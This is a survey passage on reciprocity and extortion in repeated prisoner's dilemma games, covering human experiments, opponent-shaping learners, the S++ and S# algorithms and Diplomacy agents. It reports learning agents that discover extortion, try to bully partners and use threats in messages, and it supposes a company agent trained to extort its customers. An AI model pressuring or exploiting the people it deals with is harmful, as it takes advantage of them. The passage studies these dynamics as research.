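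Chasnov and colleagues recognise that people could reduce the machine's advantage by reasoning about rules as the machine does, and that the machine could then respond at a higher level. They saw no such escalation and suggest that limited computing resources on both sides may be the reason. A simpler possible explanation is that people saw only a bar and had 20 seconds per trial.

Two people can also fail to cooperate in a movement task. Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009), in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, turned the prisoner's dilemma into a task in which two people's movements affected each other's effort. The pairs mostly settled on the Nash solution. When one person played both roles, one with each hand, they found cooperative solutions. People could evidently make the movements that cooperation required, so the pairs probably had trouble cooperating because each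 player felt only their own effort and controlled only their own hand.

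## Extortion, and how learners that extort each other come to cooperate

The machine that steered people to its own optimum had committed to a rule for reacting to them. A player can do the same in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* how much control this gives. By choosing the right probability of cooperating after each outcome of the previous round, a player can force the two average scores onto a straight line, whatever the partner does. Press and Dyson named these zero-determinant strategies after a step in their proof. Extortion strategies are the ones that enforce

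own average − P = χ × (partner's average − P),

where P is the score for mutual defection and χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. The extortioner's gain over mutual defection is then always χ times the partner's.

### Returning 60% of favours

In the donation game, the giver of a favour still loses 1 point and the receiver gains 3, and the game is now long enough that only the average points per round matter. Suppose an extortioner returns each favour with 60% probability and gives nothing after a defection. If the partner gives in a share y of the rounds, the extortioner gives in 0.6y of them. The extortioner averages 3y − 0.6y = 2.4y points, and the partner averages 1.8y − y = 0.8y. Since P is 0 in this game, the extortion factor is 3 for any y. The timing of the favours makes no difference, and Press and Dyson proved that a longer memory doesn't help the partner either.

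Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, gave a simple proof for all zero-determinant strategies. It compares the extortioner's chance of cooperating in the next round with its present move, counted as 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. Here the difference is −0.4 after mutual cooperation, −1 after the extortioner alone gave, 0.6 after the partner alone gave and 0 after mutual defection. In all four cases it equals

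0.1 × (own points − 3 × partner's points).

Over a whole game, the expected differences add up to the change in the chance of cooperating between the first round and the last, which cannot exceed 1. The expected average of "own points minus three times the partner's" is therefore within 10/N of zero after N rounds, or within a sixth of a point after 60 rounds.

Other zero-determinant strategies fix the partner's score. A player who gives after two thirds of the partner's favours and one third of the partner's defections leaves the partner with an average of 1 point a round, however the partner plays. No player can fix their own score in this way.

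A partner who adapts only to raise its own score will give in to extortion. The partner loses 1 point with each favour and gets back 1.8 on average, so its best response is always to cooperate, which earns it 0.8 points a round while the extortioner gets 2.4. Press and Dyson simulated partners who repeatedly made small changes that raised their own score. The simulations used an extortion factor of 5 and a game that paid 3 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. In every run, the partner ended up cooperating fully, earning 1.59 points a round while the extortioner earned 3.94. Press and Dyson did not prove that this always happens.

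For extortion to work, the extortioner must not adapt the way its partner does. Once the partner always cooperates, the extortioner can earn 3 points instead of 2.4 by defecting, but doing so removes the partner's reason to cooperate. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund simulated the evolution of hosts and the microbes living inside them. When the microbes adapted much faster, the hosts came to extort them and took more than 90% of the gains. When both adapted at the same speed, neither could extort the other. Two fixed extortioners do badly together, because each returns less than it receives, until neither gives anything.

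A partner who realises that the extortioner might change its strategy can withhold favours to press for better terms. Each favour withheld lowers the partner's score by 0.8 points and the extortioner's by 2.4. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Refusing makes sense only if it might bring a better offer, which it can't if the extortioner's strategy is fixed.

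### People facing fixed programs

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested this on 60 biology students in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*. Each student played 60 rounds against one of four programs, without knowing how long the game would last or that their partner was a program. Each player earned 30 cents if both cooperated and 10 cents if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 cents and the cooperator nothing.

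Two programs were extortionate and two were generous. A generous zero-determinant strategy also rewards the partner for cooperating, but when the scores fall short of mutual cooperation, it takes the larger share of the loss. The middle columns show each program's chance of cooperating after each outcome.

| Program | Both cooperated | Only the person cooperated | Only the program cooperated | Both defected | Program's earnings per round |
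|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 69% | 54% | 0% | 0% | 19.2 cents |
| Mild extortion | 86% | 79% | 0% | 0% | 20.8 cents |
| Mild generosity | 100% | 100% | 8% | 15% | 23.5 cents |
| Strong generosity | 100% | 100% | 18% | 36% | 23.7 cents |

A student who always cooperated with the strong extortioner would have earned about 19 cents a round on average, nearly twice what mutual defection paid, and the program would have earned 37 cents. But the students cooperated in only 34.2% of rounds with the extortionate programs, compared with 67.7% with the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students playing extortionate programs never cooperated, while only one of the 30 playing generous programs never did. The extortionate programs earned more than their partners, as the theory guarantees, but less than the generous programs.

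When students cooperated 10 percentage points less often with the strong extortioner, a computer program, they earned 1.1 cents less per round and the program earned 2.9 cents less. More than half the students said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

Two years later, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) reached a different conclusion, stated in the title of their article, *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*. They tested the strong extortioner and the strong generous program against 256 students at Zhejiang University. Half the students knew they were playing a fixed computer program, while the others were told only that their opponent was fixed. Games lasted at least 60 or at least 500 rounds, with a 10% chance of ending after each further round.

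| Length | Students knew it was a program | Program that earned more | Cooperation with the extortioner over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 rounds | Yes | Extortion | Rose |
| 500 rounds | No | Generosity | Fell |
| 60 rounds | Yes | No significant difference | No clear trend |
| 60 rounds | No | Generosity | No clear trend |

In the first of these conditions, the extortioner averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous program 2.26, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation. Students cooperated about equally often with both, in 68% and 65% of rounds. With the extortioner, cooperation rose from 56% in the first hundred rounds to 76% in the last hundred.

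Under the conditions both studies share, short games with an undisclosed program, Wang and colleagues also found that generosity earned more, so the difference between German and Chinese students cannot explain the conflicting conclusions. They suggest that people need time to learn the odds of a randomised strategy, and that people demand less fairness from a machine. Time alone isn't enough, since students who did not know about the program cooperated less with the extortioner as the 500 rounds went on. Many of them seem to have learned that the partner was unfair rather than that giving in would earn them more.

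Hilbe and colleagues' data support the same conclusion. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data for the two strong programs. Students cooperated about 31% of the time with either program in the first three rounds. In the last three, they cooperated 85.4% of the time with the generous program but only 33.3% with the extortioner, although both gave the same financial incentive to cooperate. A learner interested only in its own score should have moved towards cooperation with both. McAvoy and colleagues add that the gap disappears when people know they are playing a computer, but in Wang and colleagues' data it disappeared only in the long games.

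### Refusing to yield

An extortioner that tries to raise its score can respond to refusal, unlike a fixed program. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, looked for strategies against which a higher extortion factor always lowers such an extortioner's score, and called them "unbending". Generous zero-determinant strategies have this property, including one that, in the donation game, returns every favour and also gives after a quarter of defections. The table compares this strategy with a partner who gives in, and each cell lists the extortioner's average points first.

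| Favours the extortioner returns | Extortion factor | Partner always cooperates | Partner is unbending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (tit-for-tat) | 1 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 2.2 and 1.4 | 1.38 and 0.88 |
| 60% | 3 | 2.4 and 0.8 | 1.09 and 0.36 |
| 40% | 13 | 2.6 and 0.2 | 0.93 and 0.07 |

The unbending partner's responsiveness is 0.75, so an extortioner that withholds a favour saves 1 point and loses 2.25 on average. An extortioner that changes its strategy to raise its own score will therefore move up the table to tit-for-tat. Until it does, the partner's resistance reduces its own earnings from 0.8 to 0.36 points a round at an extortion factor of 3.

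Win-stay-lose-shift is not unbending in the donation game, because an extortioner playing against it earns more by returning 40% of favours (1.08 points on average) than by returning 60% (0.92 points). According to Chen and Fu, win-stay-lose-shift resists extortion only in games where a defector and a cooperator together earn less than two defectors do.

The side that holds out longer has the advantage, as in the earlier comparison of leaders and followers. Chen and Fu also modelled players who adapt to each other, and found that an unbending player could learn quickly and still bring about fair cooperation, as long as it stayed somewhat unbending.

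People sometimes try extortion too. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) report in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* that attempts succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium, and that cooperation broke down in other games. Bargaining power also matters. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, 13 of 29 players in a favourable position were extortionate. These 13 averaged 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for the others in that position, and the extortionate players' partners averaged 16.1.

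People don't always stop extorting when their partners refuse to cooperate. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, players with a chance of a €10 bonus did not become more cooperative, even though their partners often responded to extortion by defecting. These players earned less from the game than generous players without such an incentive, and earned more only when the bonus was included.

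### A learner that also values fairness

An agent could avoid both extortion and exploitation by learning with a different aim. McAvoy and colleagues first simulated pairs of selfish learners in a donation game where a favour gave the recipient twice what the giver lost. Each learner repeatedly tried small changes to its strategy and kept those that raised its own score. Only about 6% of pairs ended in mutual cooperation, and most ended in mutual defection.

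They then replaced one of the two learners with one that selects for efficiency and fairness. It keeps some changes because they raise the two players' total score and others because they narrow the gap between their scores. The larger the gap, the more often it uses the fairness test. Most pairs then reached mutual cooperation, even though the other learner was still selfish.

The process works even if both players start by always defecting. Their scores are equal, so the new learner mostly tries to raise the total and begins to give occasionally. If the partner takes advantage, a gap opens between their scores, and the fairness test favours changes that close it. The learner can thus reach a strategy that rewards cooperation enough that the selfish partner does best by cooperating. Both aims are necessary, because a learner that valued only the total ended up giving to a defector, and one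 that valued only fairness settled for equal but low scores.

This result comes close to showing how an agent should play against a self-interested person, but it has two conditions. The agent needs patience, because selfish learning did better when the players had fewer than about 20 chances to revise their strategies, and the new rule clearly did better after about 60. The agent also needs to know the partner's payoffs and how the partner would respond to a changed strategy. The simulated learners could calculate this exactly, but an agent playing a person would have to estimate it.

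### Learners that shape other learners

Artificial learners can also discover extortion by themselves. In 2018, Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA, or "learning with opponent-learning awareness". An ordinary learner asks how a change in its policy would affect its score if the partner's policy stayed the same. If θ stands for the learner's policy and φ for the partner's, it tries to increase V(θ, φ). A LOLA learner also predicts the partner's next learning step, Δφ, which depends on θ, and tries to increase

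V(θ, φ + Δφ).

It can therefore choose its behaviour partly for what the partner will learn from it, which is called shaping.

LOLA needs an explicit model of how its partner learns. Its successor, M-FOS (2022), instead learns from experience how its behaviour in one game affects a partner who updates between games. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that M-FOS learners rediscovered zero-determinant extortion on their own.

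A more recent method, Advantage Alignment, has a closer connection to returning favours. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives its formula, which for two players amounts to

credit for an action = own advantage + weight × own past advantage × partner's advantage.

"Advantage" means how much better an action turned out than the player's average expectation. The last term gives the learner more credit for actions that benefit the partner if the game has gone well for the learner so far, and for actions that hurt the partner if it has gone badly. This effect resembles the merit score in Gal and Pfeffer's model of human negotiators, but it comes from trying to influence the partner's learning rather than from data on people. Another recent method, in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026), targets the partner's beliefs instead of the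 settings of its policy.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) explained in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* why self-interested shapers may come to cooperate. A shaper does best against a naive learner, one that simply follows its own score, by extorting it. When two learners capable of extortion meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation. A population needs both kinds because shapers learn to extort by playing against naive learners and learn to cooperate by playing against each other.

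### Half the games against random strategies

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, by Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google, removed the division between naive learners and shapers. In its donation game, the giver lost 1 point and the receiver gained 2, so each player gained 1 point when both cooperated. Every game lasted 100 rounds.

Each agent was a small neural network that took the whole history of the current game as input. It played half its training games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies drawn at random. Each fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of partner it had.

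This training gave the agents two ways to learn. Within a game, an agent could work out from the history what its partner was like and adjust its play, while its network stayed the same. Between games, training changed the network. Weis and colleagues argue that each agent is therefore a naive learner within a game and a shaper across games.

The researchers tried two training methods, and both led to cooperation. One was a standard form of reinforcement learning called A2C. In the other, predictive policy improvement, a network learns to predict how games unfold and simulates 15 rounds ahead, and the agent shifts towards the actions with the best predicted results. They then add the new games to the old ones and retrain the network on all of them, 30 times over.

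In the earlier example, an agent that kept refitting its model of a person ended up in permanent defection. Here refitting led to cooperation, but only when the agents trained with both random strategies and other learners. Both methods led to mutual defection when Weis and colleagues removed the random strategies. They also led to defection when the agents still met both kinds of partner but a label at the start of each game gave a random strategy's exact probabilities or identified the partner as another learner. An agent with this information no longer had to find out during the game whom it was facing, so its partner had less opportunity to influence it.

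### How extortion turned into cooperation

To explain the result, Weis and colleagues split the process into stages, first training an agent against random strategies only. The agent learned to identify its partner and move to a best response during the game. That response must often have been to defect, because giving benefits the agent in this game only if the partner's responsiveness is above one half. If the random strategies had reacted only to the agent's last move, just one in eight would have been that responsive.

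Next, they froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by exploiting its readiness to adapt, getting more cooperation than it gave. With predictive policy improvement, the new agent earned about 0.9 points a round, slightly less than it would have earned from mutual cooperation. With A2C, it earned about 1.25, though its irregular play suggested that it had found a more complicated weakness in its partner.

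Finally, they trained two such extortioners against each other. Two fixed extortioners would have ended up with nothing, but these could still adapt. This matters because each side gains by giving more when the other returns enough favours. In the donation game with a benefit of 3, if both sides return 60% of favours, each extra favour loses the giver 1 point and brings back 1.8. The trained extortioners became more cooperative within each game, and training then reinforced the change from one game to the next.

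By the same logic, two such learners could go on to cooperate unconditionally and become easy to exploit. The random strategies probably help prevent this, because an agent that plays half its games against them has to stay ready to defect against partners who do not respond to favours. When Weis and colleagues examined agents partway through training, the agents mostly defected once they had identified a random strategy that did not resemble tit-for-tat.

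The last stage was less reliable with A2C. Pairs of A2C extortioners moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell into mutual defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training. Another weakness is that every game lasts exactly 100 rounds. Weis and colleagues consider this long enough to imitate an endless game for networks as small as theirs, but a larger network might learn to exploit the fixed ending.

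### Could a person take a learner's place?

No people took part in this study. A person could take the role of the learner that adapts within a game, but would probably adapt differently. Wang and colleagues' students took hundreds of rounds to become more cooperative with an extortioner, and did so only when they knew it was a program. After 100 rounds with an undisclosed extortioner, many people might still be refusing to cooperate.

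Refusal could lead to cooperation in a different way. An agent trained on games with people like the students in Hilbe and colleagues' experiment would earn less from extortion than from generosity, so it would have a selfish reason to become generous even if no one ever gave in to it. If it trained with people who knew they were playing a machine and played for 500 rounds, maximizing its points could instead lead it to extort them.

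The shaper's role is harder for a person to learn by trial and error. Training the agents with predictive policy improvement produced 600,000 new games, far more than anyone could play. But a person doesn't need this training, because they can reason about how the agent adapts. If the agent adapts within the game while its network stays fixed, the person may be able to extort it as the new agent extorted the frozen one. However, the frozen agent had trained only against random strategies, and an agent that had also trained with other learners might be harder to exploit.

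For mutual pressure to work as it did in the simulations, both sides also have to keep adapting over many games. A company could retrain an agent on its games with thousands of people, each of whom meets it only a few times. The agent could then learn extortion over many games, while individual customers would have little influence on what it learns unless many of them refused to give in.

### Pressure and reciprocal altruism

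Cooperation between the trained agents fits the definition of reciprocal altruism. The giver loses a point with each favour, the partner returns the favour, and the agents had learned to withhold favours from partners who did not respond to them. The definition does not depend on motives, so it applies even though the agents came to cooperate by trying to exploit each other.

Successful extortion is harder to classify. The extortioner who returns 60% of favours helps at a loss to itself and stops helping a partner who defects. Both players do better than they would by always defecting. But the partner helps in every round and is helped in only three out of five. Trivers called it subtle cheating when an individual reciprocates but gives back less than it received. This is reciprocal altruism on unfair terms, and the students in Germany were willing to lose money rather than accept them.

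## An algorithm that joins learning to bargaining targets and talk

Since people may refuse an unfair deal even when refusing loses them money, an agent has to aim for terms they might accept, make those terms worth keeping, and have something else to try if they still refuse. *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (Crandall, 2014) presents an algorithm for this purpose called S++. It works out possible agreements from the game's payoffs before play starts, and learns during play which one it can get.

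### From payoffs to strategies

S++ first lists target solutions, patterns of play the two players could repeat. Each pattern lasts one or two rounds, because a partner would struggle to recognise a longer one in a short game. Each must give both players at least what they could secure alone. The donation game, with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, has six such targets.

| Target | Agent's points per round | Person's points per round |
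|---|---|---|
| Both always give | 2 | 2 |
| They take turns giving | 1 | 1 |
| Both give, then both withhold | 1 | 1 |
| Both always withhold | 0 | 0 |
| The person always gives, the agent every other round | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| The agent always gives, the person every other round | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Crandall's own prisoner's dilemma has the same six targets. For each of the first four, S++ creates a leader strategy, which plays the agent's part of the target and punishes a partner who gains by departing from it. S++ creates no leader strategy for the two lopsided targets, because it cannot make playing along the best response for a partner who remembers only the last round.

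The algorithm also has eight follower strategies. Six play the agent's part of a target without punishing the partner, which suits a partner who is already leading. Another fits a model of how the partner reacts to the previous round and best-responds to that model. The last is a fallback that maximises the agent's worst-case payoff, which in this game means always defecting.

A leader strategy decides when to punish by keeping a score that Crandall calls guilt. It starts at zero and stays there while the partner plays their part. After a departure, it changes each round by

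partner's points − partner's target points,

but never falls below zero. The first departure adds a little extra, equal to 0.4 points in the donation game. The agent defects for as long as the partner's guilt is above zero.

Suppose the target is for both players to give, and the person withholds a favour. They earn 3 points instead of 2, so their guilt rises to 1.4 and the agent withholds in the next round. If the person withholds again, they earn 0, which is 2 below the target. This clears their guilt, and the agent goes back to giving. The person has earned 3 points over the two rounds, but would have earned 4 by cooperating.

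Someone who defects in every round alternates between earning 3 points and 0. With a continuation probability of 0.8, they can expect 8.3 points over the whole game, compared with 10 for cooperating. Cooperation is the best response to this leader strategy whenever the continuation probability is at least one half.

### Learning what to settle for

S++ chooses among its strategies by aspiration learning. Its aspiration is the number of points per round that it currently treats as achievable. Each strategy has a potential, the most it can reasonably be expected to earn. For a leader strategy, this is what the agent would earn if the partner best-responded, so the first leader has a potential of 2, the next two have 1 and the last has 0. A follower strategy for a target gets a high potential only when the partner seems to be leading towards that target.

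The aspiration starts at the highest potential, which is 2 here if the fitted model does not yet promise more. S++ considers only strategies whose potential is at least as high as its aspiration. It picks one of these, preferring to keep a strategy that is earning enough, follows it for n rounds, and then updates:

new aspiration = 0.99ⁿ × old aspiration + (1 − 0.99ⁿ) × average points in those n rounds.

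The agent therefore begins by insisting on a good agreement and considers worse ones only after failing to get it. If the person defects in every round against the first leader strategy, the agent averages −0.5 points, and its aspiration takes about 51 rounds to fall from 2 to 1, when the two leader strategies with a potential of 1 become available. In a game that lasts five rounds on average, S++ would have almost no time to learn, so its success would depend on its opening strategy.

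The safe fallback is also slow to take effect. In a game with payoffs between 0 and 1, Crandall's version switches to it permanently once the agent's total is 100 points below what it could have secured alone. In the donation game, where payoffs span 4 points, the equivalent limit is 400 points. An agent losing half a point a round would take 800 rounds to reach it, so the rule prevents endless exploitation but gives little protection in a game of ordinary length with a person.

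### How S++ avoids the collapse

After a person defects, an agent that only refits its model and plays the best response has no reason to offer another favour. When S++ uses its first leader strategy, it withholds one favour and then gives again, so the person can see that cooperation is still available and that defecting earns less.

Like the refitting agent, S++ can wrongly predict after unbroken cooperation that defecting would go unpunished. Its best-response strategy uses a fitted model, and a predicted 3 points from defecting is enough to meet an aspiration of 2. But S++ also records what each strategy has earned. If it defects and the person retaliates, the best-response strategy's average falls below the 2 points that the leader strategy was earning, and S++ can return to the leader strategy. This restores cooperation only if the person forgives the defection, which someone playing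 grim trigger would never do.

*Learning in Repeated Games* (Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues, 2014) paired eight algorithms with copies of themselves in a prisoner's dilemma that gave each player 0.6 points for mutual cooperation and 0.2 for mutual defection. Only S++ reached mutual cooperation within 100 rounds. Fictitious play and a program that modelled its partner's reactions to the previous round and best-responded both fell to mutual defection in that time. After 100 rounds, the other five were still scoring about as much as random play would.

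### Twenty-five algorithms in 144 kinds of game

An algorithm can have low external regret and still earn low payoffs, so Crandall judged algorithms by "disappointment", which is policy regret extended to cover strategies that learn. No algorithm can guarantee low disappointment with an unknown partner. To prove this, Crandall describes a partner who cooperates for 100 rounds and then keeps cooperating only if the learner's first 100 moves matched a secret sequence.

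Low disappointment with many known kinds of partner is a more realistic aim. Crandall added the aspiration test to four existing methods for choosing among strategies. In ten games with twelve partner algorithms, all four then had an average disappointment below 0.05 after 1,000 rounds, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1. Crandall attributes most of the improvement to steadier behaviour. The original methods tried one strategy after another in the early rounds, so adaptive partners had no consistent behaviour to adapt to.

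*Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017) reports a larger comparison, with 25 algorithms and all 144 types of game in which two players each have two actions and rank the four outcomes without ties. The researchers ranked the algorithms on six measures of success in games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds, so each algorithm has 18 ranks. The table shows nine of the algorithms.

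| Algorithm | Average rank | Best rank | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1.2 | 1 | 2 |
| Manipulator (leads, best-responds or plays safe) | 3.7 | 2 | 8 |
| Bully (leads towards its own advantage) | 4.8 | 1 | 20 |
| Fictitious play | 8.1 | 1 | 16 |
| Q-learning | 14.4 | 4 | 20 |
| Generalised generous tit-for-tat | 15.3 | 8 | 23 |
| Exp3 (minimises regret) | 17.2 | 6 | 25 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 17.6 | 9 | 25 |
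| Random play | 24.4 | 23 | 25 |

Tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift do well in prisoner's dilemmas, but most of these games were of other kinds, so their low ranks do not make them poor strategies for exchanging favours. Fictitious play, which best-responds to a simple model of its opponent, came second on average payoff in games of 100 rounds but only fourteenth in games of 50,000.

In Chicken, a game where each player wants the other to back down, S++ first tried to bully a copy of itself and turned to fair strategies only when that failed. It also taught one of the simpler learners to accept being bullied, and accepted the same treatment from Bully, a partner that would not give way.

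### People, with and without messages

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also tested S++ on 58 people, mostly graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Each played four games of at least 50 rounds without knowing whether the partner was a person or a program, and earned between $5 and $15 depending on their points. S++ did about as well with people as people did with each other, which was a modest standard because people often failed to find agreements that would have benefited both sides. In a later study of four games, people and S++ reached the cooperative outcome in fewer than 30% of rounds.

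A move can be ambiguous. If an agent withholds a favour, the person may not know whether this is a temporary punishment or the agent has turned selfish. Crandall and colleagues extended S++ to exchange short messages and called the result S#, pronounced "S sharp". Before each round, both players could choose non-binding messages from a fixed list that included proposals, threats and praise.

S# bases its messages on the strategy it is following. When it follows a leader strategy, it can propose a pattern of play and threaten to punish departures from it. After a departure, it can announce the punishment and later say that it forgives the partner. S# also uses the partner's proposals to choose its next strategy. It considers only strategies that meet its aspiration and fit the latest proposal, and if there are none, it chooses as S++ would. If a person in the donation game proposed that both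 players give, S# would turn to the first target immediately. If the person proposed that S# give every round and the person give in only half of them, S# would earn only 0.5 points a round, and it would ignore the proposal while its aspiration was higher.

In the final experiment, 66 volunteers played Chicken, a prisoner's dilemma and a game that rewards taking turns. Their partners were other people or S#, and the interface hid which. Messages doubled the share of rounds with mutual cooperation in both kinds of pairing. Many participants could not tell S# from a human player, and they rated its messages about as useful as those of people. The messages differed in tone, though. S# used more threats and expressions of anger, and people used more praise.

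Pairs of S# programs cooperated more than pairs of people or mixed pairs, which Crandall and colleagues attribute to two differences in behavior. S# rarely defected once both players were cooperating, whereas many people did, and nearly all of them earned less as a result. S# also usually did what it had said it would do, while a sizeable share of people broke some of their promises. Crandall and colleagues estimate that two people would have cooperated almost as often as two S# programs if everyone had kept their promises and continued cooperating once they had started.

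Messages helped pairs of people as much as they helped a person paired with S#, so the improvement did not depend on an ability unique to the algorithm. People's usual ways of reaching an agreement also worked with S#. The experiment did not separate the effects of proposals, threats and listening. It also hid which players were programs, so it did not test how people behave when they know their partner is one, which a later section covers.

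*How AI Wins Friends and Influences People in Repeated Games* (Oudah, Rahwan and colleagues, 2018) examined the wording of the algorithm's messages. The 96 participants played four games, half of them with S# and half with a more lenient algorithm called EEE#. Each participant met four kinds of partner: courteous and appreciative, insulting and boastful, factual without emotion, and silent. The researchers measured points and asked people whether they would play with the same partner again. The most successful agent on both measures learned quickly, explained what it was doing and was courteous. Agents that lacked any one of these qualities did worse. Courtesy would matter more outside the laboratory, where people can stop dealing with an agent that wins points but annoys them.

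### Partners with conventions of their own

S++ makes few assumptions about its partner and relies on already having a suitable strategy. An agent could instead assume that people already know how to cooperate with each other, and learn by watching them. Loftin and Oliehoek showed that an agent must assume something about how its partner adapts. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate in Populations* (Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin, 2025) makes two assumptions about the population that partners come from.

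- Its members are consistent, meaning that each has low average external regret at the end of the game, with high probability, whoever the partner is.
- Its members are compatible, meaning that when any two of them play together, their payoffs are very likely to be about as good as in some Nash equilibrium of the single round that no other Nash equilibrium improves on for both players.

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues call such a population socially intelligent. Their example is the surgeons in a hospital, who prefer to work at different speeds but can operate with a new colleague because they have the same training. An AI assistant has records of surgeons working together but does not know its next partner's preferences. It aims to keep "altruistic regret" low. This is the amount by which the partner's payoff falls short of what they would get in the worst of those good equilibria.

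The assistant first imitates a surgeon for a few rounds, long enough for the pair to reach a good way of working. It then commits to a fixed strategy based on how they have played so far. Suppose they settle on operating cautiously, which is worth 7 to an inexperienced partner. If the assistant stays cautious, a balanced approach would earn the partner 5 and a fast one 3. A partner with low regret will therefore stay cautious most of the time, and the assistant no longer needs to know how a human surgeon would react to each new situation.

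The main theorem bounds the partner's expected average loss by the sum of three terms. The first is the error in imitating people during the opening rounds, which shrinks with more records. The second is how far members of the population fall short of perfect compatibility. The third is how far they fall short of perfect consistency, weighted by the share of the game left after the imitation phase.

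This approach needs fewer records than pure imitation. With two actions, each further round of imitation multiplies the bound on the number of records by at least four, because the right move can depend on everything that has happened so far. By this measure, imitating for 20 rounds takes over a billion times as many records as imitating for five.

Neither assumption is enough alone. If partners are only compatible, they might punish a single mistake for the rest of the game, so the agent would have to imitate them perfectly. If they are only consistent, they might have settled on a poor outcome, and their play might reveal nothing about what they want. Even with both assumptions, the agent needs records, because the population may recognise its own members by an arbitrary sequence of opening moves.

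This theory excludes reciprocal altruism in the donation game because consistent players must almost always defect. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues note this problem for the prisoner's dilemma. Since mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the single round, an agent that defects alongside its partner has no altruistic regret. Tit-for-tat players do not count as socially intelligent, even if they cooperate well.

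The theory suits cases where people want to coordinate and disagree mainly about how. The same three researchers, Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin, apply it to office assistants in *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (2025). They describe a team whose members stop telling an assistant about their personal constraints after it repeatedly ignores them. Records of people working together might contain no examples of this reaction, so an assistant trained only to imitate those people would not have learned to ask about constraints.

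### Staying close to human play

A third approach combines a computed equilibrium with a model of how people play. Bakhtin and colleagues used it in 2022 for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe and often need each other's support to take any. They studied a version in which players cannot exchange messages. An agent that learns only by playing copies of itself may reach a sound equilibrium whose conventions no human player shares.

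Their program first learns from records of human games how likely people are to make each move. It then searches for an equilibrium in which every player gains from good results but pays a penalty for departing from the human model. The resulting strategy chooses each move with a probability proportional to

human probability × e^(expected points/λ),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A very large λ reproduces human play, and a very small one gives an ordinary best response.

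In a single round of the donation game, defecting earns 1 point more than giving. If people give 60% of the time, the agent therefore gives 36% of the time with λ = 1 and only 1% with λ = 0.2. Two agents with λ = 1 would average 0.7 points each per round, whereas players at the Nash equilibrium get nothing.

The agent gives these favours just as often to a partner who never gives, so they are not reciprocal. It can reciprocate only if its expected points include later rounds or its human model takes account of what the partner did. With a continuation probability of 0.8 and a partner who cooperates after 80% of favours and 20% of defections, each favour brings the agent an average net gain of 0.44 points. The agent with λ = 1 would then give 70% of the time. The penalty keeps the agent making some of the moves that people make, so it is less likely to switch abruptly to permanent defection,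 but selfish partners can take advantage of this.

Bakhtin and colleagues entered two versions of the program in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Both had higher average scores than every person who played more than two games. But Diplomacy's players divide a fixed total, so a high score does not measure how often the program returned support or whether its partners benefited from dealing with it.

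### Reciprocity by design

Arguably, S++ is no evidence that learning leads to reciprocal altruism, because Crandall supplied the targets, the punishments and the forgiveness, and set the first aspiration high enough to rule out poor agreements. Similarly, the Diplomacy program takes its conventions from human games. But the agents that Weis and colleagues trained started with no such strategies and still learned to return favours.

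But access to reciprocal strategies was not enough. Exp3 could choose from the same rich set as S++ and still had an average rank of 17.2. EEE, the method behind the more lenient agent in Oudah and colleagues' experiment, averaged 9.1 with that set. Both lacked S++'s way of deciding which strategy to follow and when to give up on it. The designer also could not control the partner. Copies of S++ had to learn that they could not exploit each other, and people had to decide whether to accept a proposal from a stranger who might not keep to it.

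This reply is better supported for programs than for people. The rankings come from games between algorithms, and no experiment paired people with a version of S# that could talk but not punish. Some of the participants' cooperation may have come from a habit of responding well to friendly proposals rather than from learning how S# behaved.

Supplying the strategies also makes learning much faster. The agents in Weis and colleagues' study played hundreds of thousands of games, while S++ can establish cooperation with a copy of itself within 100 rounds. Crandall did not build a commitment to fairness into S++. It will take more than it gives if its partner tolerates this, so a person who wants fair terms has to insist on them.

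## Agents that set their own generosity by their estimate of the partner's

S++ returns favours because this earns it points, and it has no interest in how its partner fares. A designer can instead build an agent that values the partner's points directly, by making it maximise

own points + w × partner's points,

where w is the agent's altruism weight. A selfish agent has a weight of 0, and an agent with a weight of 1 cares equally about both players. In the donation game, where giving up 1 point brings the partner 3, even a favour that nobody will ever return is worth giving if 3w is greater than 1, which means a weight above one third.

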